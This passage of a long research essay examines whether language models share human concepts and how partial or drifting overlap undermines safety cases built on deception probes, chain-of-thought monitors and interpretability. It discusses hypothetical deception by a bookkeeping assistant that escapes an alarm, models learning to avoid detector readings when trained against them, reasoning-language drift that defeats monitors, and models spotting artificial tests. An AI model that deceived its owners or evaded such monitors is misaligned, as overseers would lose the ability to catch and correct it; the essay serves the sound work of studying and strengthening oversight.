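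The reply shows that a pattern exists, but the first claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis also requires the summaries to be compact. The shortest accurate description of cruelty might include a fairly full description of what people care about. A model that already represents people in detail would need to add little to represent cruelty, but a system that had learned only about physics and medicine would first have to build nearly all of that description. Its nearest compact concept might be something like "causes tissue damage", which includes surgery and leaves out the joke, the visit and the silence.

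### What the theorems do not establish

One criticism that Chan and colleagues published two years before the translation theorem is that information theory ignores how a mind stores information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored his latent in a form scrambled by such a function, it would still determine Alice's, and the theorem would hold, but nobody could carry out the translation. A human concept could be fully present in a model in this sense even though no usable probe could read it. Training probably doesn't select for scrambled concepts, but the theorem doesn't rule out a representation that is merely very inconvenient to translate.

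Another criticism is that the result depends on how someone divides the world into parts. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If the parts are the two positions, either one shows which side the particles are on, so that fact is redundant. But physicists also describe such systems by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance doesn't show which side they are on. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the parts. This assumption is a serious limitation for value-laden concepts, because "betrayal" did badly on the redundancy test when the parts were two people's behaviour and well when they were two halves of a library.

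The 2025 theorem does answer a third criticism, which is that an earlier result in Wentworth's programme covered only information that survives over an unlimited distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it, but noise erases that information long before it could affect another galaxy, so the earlier result barely applied to gears. The new theorem applies to two parts at any distance and allows for errors.

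Chan and colleagues also pointed out that several central claims had no theorem to support them: that minds will learn natural abstractions, that these form a discrete set and that they are compact. The translation theorem does not prove them either. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect minds to learn natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that still accounts for the connection between two parts, so a mind with limited capacity would tend to use it. This is plausible, but Chan and colleagues are right that experiments are a better way to settle such claims.

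Even temperature is a less clear-cut case than it seems. The physical theory behind it involves choices that the physical facts do not determine. For instance, to count the arrangements of molecules that fit a given state of a gas, a physicist has to divide the possible positions and speeds into cells of some size. Temperature also measures different things in different systems. In a thin gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but radiation has a temperature and no molecules. More generally, physicists use different concepts at different scales, and there is not always a smooth transition from one set to another. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, and explaining the pattern that people actually see there takes ideas from both ray and wave theory. These examples make it less likely that every mind would arrive at the same set of concepts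 at every scale, though they do not refute the translation theorem, which takes the parts as given.

If so, the human concepts in current models need another explanation, and their training data is an obvious one. Cameras record the wavelengths people can see, photographers point them at things people find interesting, and writers describe what people care about. Models trained on these images and texts would acquire human concepts even if nothing about the world itself made those concepts natural to learn.

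Human writing is a more convincing source for a model's value-laden concepts than the structure of the world. This is encouraging for today's language models, since human writing is full of judgements about betrayal and harm. But it supports a weaker assurance, because a model would have these concepts as a result of how its developers trained it, whereas any sufficiently capable system would acquire concepts that came from the structure of the world. Developers who rely on these concepts would have to check them again whenever they trained the model on data that people did not write, such as simulations or the model's own attempts at a task.

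## How much overlap between models and people has been measured

If models get their concepts from the structure of the world, models trained on very different data should come to represent things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is already happening. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger and more capable models converge on the same statistical representation of the world that produces them.

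### Models compared with other models

Huh and colleagues scored how alike two models are by giving both the same set of items. For each item, they listed the few others that each model represented most similarly to it, called its nearest neighbours, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. A score of 1 means that the lists are always identical. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of visual tasks also agreed more with one another. To compare language models with vision models, the researchers gave Wikipedia captions to the language models and the matching pictures to the vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models.

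The overlap was small, though, with the highest scores around 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference. With lists of ten neighbours, 0.16 means that the two models share fewer than two in ten. If the neighbours came from 1,000 other pictures, two unrelated models would score about 10/1,000 = 0.01, so 0.16 is still far above chance.

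This score compares models only with each other, so it measures none of the five relations between a model and people. It also covers only what a camera can record. A photograph of Ben passing on Anna's secret, for example, would leave out everything that makes it a betrayal. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", but their mathematical argument assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event.

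In one reported comparison with human perception, language models trained on text arranged colour words roughly as people see the colours, with similar shades close together. This is evidence that a human concept can be readable in a model that has never had the experience behind it.

### Correcting the scores for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the width and depth of large models inflate similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common. Width is the number of activations in each layer. Many popular measures compare all the items at once, and for these the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n the number of items. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is the highest of 960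 scores if one model has 24 layers and the other has 40.

The correction is to shuffle the items, so that each caption is paired with a random picture, and to repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. Only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores counts. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from the measures that compare all the items at once. The overlap between lists of neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. For example, two models might both place a spaniel next to a terrier, but at different distances.

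The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that correcting for the search over layers can be enough to remove a trend, and concludes that convergence on the larger structure is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the measures also compare different things, so they differ in more than whether they capture local or global structure.

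A safety claim needs more than agreement about which items are neighbours. Two models could arrange the same hundred statements in the same order, from tactful omissions to outright fraud, so that each statement had nearly the same neighbours in both. Yet one model might start calling the statements deceptive at number 30 and the other at number 70.

### Whether shared training data explains the agreement

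Models may also resemble each other because they have similar designs and learn from the same human-made data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues for this explanation in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On one common measure, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained models scored 0.612. Trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and they were more alike in how they represented a question than in how they got from it to an answer. The paper attributes the remaining convergence to the models' common architecture and the statistics of human language. The width effect that Gröger and colleagues describe could also account for part of the 0.864, in which case the figure is mainly evidence against the measure.

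Some of Huh and colleagues' own results fit the rival explanation. The CLIP models, which learn from pictures together with human descriptions, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did. Their agreement fell after further training to sort pictures into fixed categories. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

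A better test would use a capable model that had learned without human examples. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, comes close, because it learned only from the rules and from games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reported that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. People and AlphaZero probably share these concepts because they are useful for winning at chess. This result is good evidence for natural abstraction within chess, but there is no comparable model of social life in which to look for concepts such as entitlement or betrayal.

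Models can also share stable associations that people cannot fully make sense of. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues studied features that respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They found that these features carry over between language models with different designs and training, and that they influence what the models do. Measuring how similar models are to each other therefore can't substitute for measuring how similar they are to people.

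### Models compared with people

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared vision models with people by having both pick the odd one out of three pictures. A model's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched people, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. This counts against the idea that scale alone will bring models' concepts into line with ours. Models represented food and animals well but did poorly on royal and sports-related objects. The task tests something close to a matching boundary, though only for things that can be photographed.

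In language models, the available evidence suggests that abstract concepts match human ones better than concrete concepts do, although Yudkowsky predicts the largest differences for concepts that depend on the mind using them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of 4,442 words. The models matched people best on qualities such as emotional tone, less well on what can be seen or heard, and worst on what involves moving the body. Text contains much more information about feelings than about how it feels to kick a ball. But rating a word as pleasant is much easier than applying an abstract concept to a case, such as deciding whether a supplier was owed the next order.

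Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, had GPT-3.5 rate how morally wrong the actions in 464 short scenarios were. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, then made small changes of wording that greatly changed a scenario's meaning, such as having someone cut an old man's beard to shave him rather than to shame him. These changes shifted people's ratings much more than the models'. The models had seemed to share the human boundary between acceptable and wrong actions on the original scenarios, but the reworded ones showed that they shared it only in part. Neither result shows what a model is motivated to do.

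### Why an average hides a rare concept

A model can have a high average score and still fail completely on the one concept that a safety claim relies on. Suppose a test covers 1,000 concepts, and the bookkeeping assistant matches people perfectly on all of them except "hidden payment", which it gets entirely wrong. It would score 99.9%, but an assistant that made small errors everywhere and scored 95% might be much safer for the business. The problem is worse when the concept is rare and the test is a random sample of real cases. If one payment in 10,000 is hidden, a program that classifies every payment as open agrees with the auditors 99.99% of the time.

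Broad distinctions can also dominate a comparison. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts from the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The collection effectively used only about ten independent directions, according to a standard formula. Gemma and Llama models had matching directions, and the leading one also helped separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. The median concept had about two thirds of its strength in the six leading directions. Models could therefore agree well on average because they all distinguish good from bad, while the difference between betrayal and ordinary disappointment lay in the remaining third.

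To be confident that a model handles a rare concept correctly, a developer has to test that concept specifically. Being 95% confident that a model misjudges fewer than 1% of hidden payments would take about 300 independent examples with no mistakes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If one in 10,000 payments is hidden, finding 300 by random sampling would mean checking about three million payments. Developers would normally write the examples themselves instead, so the test would cover only the kinds of hiding they thought of.

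### Concept vectors for hundreds of human concepts

Testing concepts one at a time has become cheap. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe a method that needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept:

1. At each layer of the model, they train a predictor to tell from the activations whether a prompt involves the concept. Unlike a simple probe, the predictor can pick up patterns that are not straight lines in the space of activations.
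2. They calculate which directions in that space most affect the predictor's output, and take the strongest one as the layer's concept vector.
3. To detect the concept, they combine the readings along these vectors from all the layers. They also steer the model with these vectors, at every layer at once.

A detector built this way on Llama 3.1 8B was right 93.8% of the time on one test of whether an answer was made up. When Llama judged the answers itself, it was right only 60% of the time, and the much larger GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time. On this test, the concept was easier to read from Llama's activations than from its written judgments. On another hallucination test, however, the detector was right only 68.4% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o.

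A later version, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole et al., *Science*, 2026), extended the work to 512 concepts, including fears, moods, kinds of expert, places and famous people. Vectors extracted in one language could steer the model in others, which suggests they represent something more general than particular words. Newer and larger models were easier to steer.

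This is the broadest evidence so far that human concepts, including social and emotional ones, can be read from language models' activity, and that changing that activity changes what the models write. It is weaker evidence about whether the models' concepts have the same boundaries as ours, since a vector that makes a model sound fearful might also be active for caution or bad weather. Because the researchers chose all 512 concepts, the study measures how many of our concepts can be found in a model, but not how much of the model's activity they describe.

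### Neurons with one main meaning

An estimate of coverage has to start from the model's own parts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand far more of a model's neurons, the individual units within a layer, than most researchers believed. Many neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early vision model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects V-shapes.

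A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The Hindustan Times describes a similar exercise on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, of which Cammarata's 2023 project had interpreted 1.7%. In a new random sample of 500 neurons, about 70% had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points.

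The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything*, so they should not be read as a rise. Cammarata himself warns that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

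Two studies from November 2026 used stricter tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. If errors were equally common in both directions and the neuron were active in one passage out of 1,000, only about 2% of the passages picked out using the description would activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron added the name "John" in two unrelated settings, a prompt about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and another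 about who wrote one of the Gospels.

These results concern whether people can interpret the model's units and what the units do when active. A unit can be interpretable without matching an ordinary human concept. For example, "V-shaped" groups cats with cars, and Cammarata describes a neuron for the righteous feeling of finding that a bargain works better than the expensive version. Most people would recognise that feeling, but English has no word for it. He reports that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found.

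Nanda's most important objection is that harmless concepts can combine into a harmful plan, even if every neuron has exactly one clear meaning. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. The number of combinations also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on each word or word fragment for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, but about twenty times as many neurons, which makes about 400 times as many pairs.

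Cammarata answers that researchers should study how neurons drive one another as well as what each one detects, and that every part they explain makes the parts around it easier to explain. He also expects "deception" to break up into finer components that researchers will only discover by looking. This research programme is reasonable and may eventually make plans as readable as neurons are now. Until then, a figure of 90% for neurons does not establish the coverage needed to claim that something is absent from a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that even for detecting harmful text, neurons that researchers chose by their meaning usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

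### Teaching people a model's concepts

Overlap can also increase if people learn concepts that the model has and they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and a weaker version of the program could learn it from example positions.

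Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. There were only four players, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, it is encouraging that people could pick up at least part of a concept that no human had taught them.

The conditions were favourable, though. The pupils were among the best players in the world. The researchers had discarded every concept that another network could not learn from examples, so the experiment does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. Chess also has a clear standard of success, so a grandmaster who misunderstands a concept will lose games. An auditor may never discover that they have misunderstood a bookkeeping assistant's concept of a "settled account".

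Someone who can solve positions may still be unable to name what they have learned, and a safety case has to put its claims into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. In their demonstration, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. One word made the model's answers meet a requested length, and another made them more varied.

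Both of those words stood for things people already understood. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant. They tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they contained words that a human reader would find unrelated to the behaviour.

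## How partial or drifting overlap weakens an assurance

Suppose the company behind the bookkeeping assistant installs an alarm for deception. Usually, when the assistant deceives an owner, it represents what it is doing in a way that matches the human concept, and the alarm catches 95% of these episodes. In the remaining episodes, an owner who knew all the facts would still call it deception, but the assistant represents it as something else, such as tidying the accounts. The alarm catches only 10% of those. If f is the share of episodes that fit the human concept, the share that the alarm misses is

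0.05f + 0.90(1 − f).

When every episode fits, the alarm misses 5%. When 90% fit, it misses 13.5%, and when 70% fit, it misses 30.5%.

The company can measure the 95% by writing test cases and counting how many the alarm catches. To measure f, it would need a representative sample of the assistant's real deceptions, including those that nobody has noticed. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help it measure f. Three hundred cases without a miss would again limit the miss rate to about 1%, at 95% confidence, but only for cases like those tested. If only 90% of real episodes are like them, the alarm could still miss about 10.9% of all real episodes.

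When f is unknown, a developer can't reliably tell from the number of alarms even whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. If one model deceives 100 times and f is 90%, the alarm goes off about 86 times. If its successor deceives 120 times but f has fallen to 60%, the alarm goes off about 73 times, so alarms fall by about 15% even though deception has risen by 20%.

Shortcuts in the training examples can leave a detector with a boundary that only partly matches the human concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that seem to track reasoning because they are more active on text that contains it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these candidates became active when the team inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. The features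 may have been tracking the words that usually accompany reasoning. A deception detector with the same flaw would do well on test cases that contain the usual words and badly on the rest.

Both the 95% and f can also change after the company has finished testing.

### Further training

Companies often compress a released model to run it more cheaply, or fine-tune it on examples of a new task. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether probes still work after such changes. Duan trained probes on two small chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers gave 2,520 comparisons of a probe's AUROC before and after an update.

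Compression did little damage to the probes, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method. It fell that far in 43% of comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning and in 54% after fine-tuning of a compressed model. In nearly 14% of the fine-tuned cases, AUROC ended below 0.70, the threshold Duan had set in advance for calling a probe unusable. The personal-information probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all comparisons, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information.

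An alarm in use needs a threshold that produces few false alarms, and at such a threshold the losses were larger than AUROC suggests. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary cases, the share of high-stakes cases they caught fell by a median of nearly 12 percentage points. If the bookkeeping alarm's 95% fell by about the same amount, to 83%, and f stayed at 90%, its misses would rise from 13.5% to 24.3%.

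The old probes failed because the updated models still represented the same concepts, but in slightly different directions. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of these models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage from heavier retraining. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on the original kind of test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't change its score.

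The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's probes were trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, as were the refusal probes that held up best in Duan's study. Fine-tuning seems to disturb some concepts much more than others. Neither study tested a probe for deception, so a developer can't assume that deception is one of the stable concepts.

In Tsatsos's study, changing the test cases harmed detection far more than changing the model did. With the model unchanged, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another collection, OR-Bench.

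Good general performance after an update doesn't show that the internal evidence still holds, even when the update only compresses the model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan kept a sparse autoencoder fixed and changed only the model's weights. Compression could damage the autoencoder's features while the model predicted text about as well as before.

### A new generation of model

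Developers often train a new generation of a model from scratch. The new model's activations then have different coordinates from the old model's, and sometimes a different number of them, so a probe trained on the old model does not work on the new one. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference texts. Every model processes the same reference texts, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be used on another's without new labels.

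Transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC that probes achieved on their own model, but results varied widely. Among six models from three families, AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959 for probes that predicted the right answers to exam questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, which keeps only 58% of the part above chance. On one of two safety tests, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even when the researchers chose the source probe that had transferred best elsewhere.

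Bakker and Louizos add that a transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the new model reads the same property easily, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the new model lacks the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also finds that monitors can move between models without new labels, but recommends checking whether the texts used to match the two models cover the cases the monitor is meant for.

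Even a perfect transfer would reproduce only the old detector, and f could still fall if the new model could mislead people in ways the old one couldn't. Behavioural tests can also become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* observes that a new generation of models may easily recognise that a test is artificial, even if it looked realistic to the previous generation. This doesn't always make the model look better than it is. In one study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about how somebody will judge them respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.

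### Reinforcement learning and the language of reasoning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, without prescribing how it reaches them. Experiments on small models have found that this changes their concepts little, although one might expect it to change them more than training on human examples does. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and during reinforcement learning on maths, so that each feature corresponded to the same direction throughout.

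Over 13 checkpoints, only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the last layers. Those that grew stronger mostly handled formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Adding these features to the original model raised its share of correct answers in the required format from 5% to 19%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Most of the early improvement came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read, though much longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat.

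*SAEPO* (2026) reports a similar result for another small Qwen model. On the same maths and code, between 94.3% and 97.1% of the thousand features most often active before reinforcement learning were still in the top thousand afterwards.

This is good evidence that such training leaves a model's most common concepts in place. But an alarm for hidden payments depends on a concept that is unlikely to be among the thousand most active features on maths problems. Developers also train their largest models for much longer and on much more varied tasks.

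There is more reason to worry about the words models reason in. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, of how this writing can depart from ordinary English: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. In a more serious example, a small model trained by reinforcement learning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

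Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They prove that training on written examples keeps drift below a fixed limit, because the examples themselves are a fixed distance from human language. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer sets no such limit, since any reasoning that leads to the right answer earns the same reward.

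In the experiments, drift arose on tasks that the original model could not do. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data also drifted in different ways. A monitor that had learned to follow the reasoning from one run might therefore misread the reasoning from another.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may have to trade performance for readable reasoning. The conclusion follows less directly than this suggests, because their measure also counts it as drift when a model gives right answers more often than people do. To approach the highest reward, a model must put nearly all its probability on the right answer, and since people sometimes give wrong ones, the measured drift grows without limit. A model that solved every problem in plain English would have drifted just as far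 by this measure. They reply that, on problems most people get wrong, typical human reasoning followed by the right answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could also write the clear and correct reasoning that only a few people produce.

A cited result from DeepSeek is a better sign of a tradeoff. Penalizing one of its models for mixing languages made the model's reasoning easier to read but its results worse.

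*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two things that may slow drift. Developers usually penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and its final answers still have to make sense to people. But the penalty might not prevent a change of meaning. In the bookkeeping assistant's reasoning, "settled" could come to mean "not worth mentioning" while every sentence still looked like ordinary English.

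Training that rewards low readings on a detector can also weaken an assurance, because the model may learn to avoid the readings rather than the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that probes kept fixed during such training can fail. A developer who trains against one detector therefore also needs evidence from a detector that was not used in the training.

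### When people change what they mean

Overlap can also shrink because human concepts change while the model stays the same. Fearnley and Habli take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional and repeated aggression by children against someone less powerful. It later came to include bullying among adults at work, exclusion, online abuse, and single or unintended acts.

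A probe that learned "bullying" from labels written in the 1970s would miss most of this. It would still score well on its original test set, because those labels would be equally out of date. Retraining the probe on the same labels would not help. Somebody would have to notice that the word's meaning had changed and relabel the cases.

The experiments on model updates do not measure this kind of drift, but Tsatsos's threshold result gives a rough indication of how much a different boundary could matter. XSTest and OR-Bench each use their own standard for which requests are unsafe, but their prompts are also very different, so we cannot tell how much of the fall from 90% to 19–34% was due to disagreement about harm.

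A wider concept of "safety" isn't necessarily worse, and Fearnley and Habli don't take a position on whether the change is progress. Even if everyone welcomes it, a developer is left with evidence for a claim that customers no longer understand in the same way.

### How the gaps enter a safety case

Each of these gaps enters a safety case as a defeater.

| Gap | Step that may fail | Claim it damages most |
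|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap from the start | The alarm caught 95% in tests, so it will catch 95% in use | Alarm |
| Further training | The probe reads the updated model as it read the tested one | Alarm |
| New generation | Existing descriptions cover nearly all the safety-relevant activity | Absence |
| Drift in the language of reasoning | The words in the model's reasoning have their ordinary meaning | Alarm that reads the reasoning |
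| Training against a detector | A low reading means that the concept is not active | Absence |
| Change in what people mean | The concept in the evidence is the one in the claim | Disposition |

Alarms are so vulnerable to drift because they have to work on every future case, and both the cases and the model keep changing. A new model generation weakens an absence claim more than fine-tuning does, because researchers have to describe the model's activity again almost from scratch. Training against a detector is also especially harmful to an absence claim, since the detector's low readings may be most of the evidence that a plan is absent.

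A change in meaning most weakens an assurance that depends on the model's disposition to refuse, because what the model refuses is fixed in its weights. The bookkeeping company can relabel its test cases in a week, but it would have to retrain the assistant to change what the assistant refuses.

Positive findings are the most durable claims that rest on a model's internals. If researchers established in March that the assistant represented an invoice as a duplicate, no later change to the assistant makes that finding false. They have to be careful when their evidence is a line of its written reasoning, because the meanings of its words may already have drifted by March.

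Most of these defeaters don't invalidate the original measurements. The alarm did catch 95% of the test cases, but the company can't refute the objection that f might be low. Under the strict method, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, so the company must accept f as a residual doubt. It can still say how large that doubt may be. If the alarm has to miss fewer than 10% of episodes, f must be above 94%. The safety case could state that figure as an assumption, which a reviewer could challenge by looking for past incidents that did not fit.

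### Retesting and expiry dates

The obvious remedy is to retest after each training run. Duan recommends retesting a probe by default after any fine-tuning, and making spot checks after compression. Labelled cases are the main expense. Testing the company's alarm on ten kinds of deception, with 300 new cases each, would take 3,000 cases per round, or 36,000 a year with monthly updates. The company could reuse old cases, but the more often it adjusts the alarm to fit them, the less a good score on them shows that the alarm works on new ones.

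One way Duan found to save money is to predict, from information available before the update, which probes are most likely to fail, and check those first. When the budget covered rechecking only 30% of the probes, this caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing which probes to check.

The other is to repair a probe without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and the updated model, learned a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. Of the 216 probes tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was low, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of what it had lost or its AUROC rose back above 0.70. Even so, the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level. Such a repair can restore the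 95% in the bookkeeping example, but it cannot raise f.

A safety case could also give each piece of evidence an expiry date. Evidence from a probe would naturally expire at an event, such as the next fine-tuning run or the switch to a new model generation. During a long run of reinforcement learning, it makes sense to check both early and late, because Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the growth in the strengthened features happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. Evidence that depends on what people mean by "harm" needs a calendar date, because that meaning can change without a training run.

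Giving every detector the same expiry date would be wasteful, because large drops were seven times as common for Duan's most fragile probes as for the most stable. If nobody is ready to renew the evidence when it expires, the company would have to withdraw or restrict the assistant, and it would be tempted to extend the date instead.

### Whether a second detector helps

The benefit of adding another detector depends on whether it misses the same cases. Suppose that 90% of deceptive episodes fit the human concept, and the company adds a second probe, trained on similar labels, which also catches 95% of fitting episodes and 10% of the others. Even if the two probes' errors are independent within each group, together they miss

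0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.90² ≈ 8.3%

of episodes. Someone who had seen only the test results would expect 0.05², or 0.25%.

Now suppose that the second detector is instead an auditor who checks bank records and catches 60% of episodes, whether or not they fit the concept. On its own this is a much worse detector than the probe. Together with the first probe, however, it misses

0.4 × 13.5% = 5.4%,

which is better than two good probes with the same blind spot.

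Comparing two detectors can also give a misleading estimate of how much they miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping it twice and counting the animals caught both times. The same calculation on 1,000 deceptive episodes, using the two similar probes, gives an estimated total of about 920, which leaves out most of the 100 episodes that neither probe detects well.

The most useful additions are therefore detectors that do not depend on the same labels, activations or people. Neel Nanda makes a related point in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Many researchers argued that only interpretability could expose a deceptive model, because a model can fake its behaviour more easily than its internal states. Nanda used to agree, but now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He would use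 both as imperfect layers of defence.

Outside assessors can also provide independence, but they cost more. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026 to examine its models. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The claim about detectability is an alarm claim, so the result will become less reliable as OpenAI trains its models further.

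### How developers now rate the tools

Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team spent years mainly trying to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts. The team found a complete explanation difficult to reach, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

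Developers may soon learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Drift makes written reasoning harder to read, but in these cases there is also less of it. Anthropic therefore wants better monitors that inspect activations directly. It also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved. Such investigations mostly call for positive findings.

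According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are proving practical, and monitors based on them already run on Anthropic's deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is sensible because nobody knows f for these monitors. A safety case could cite such a monitor as one of several sources of evidence, but it could not rest an absence claim on it.

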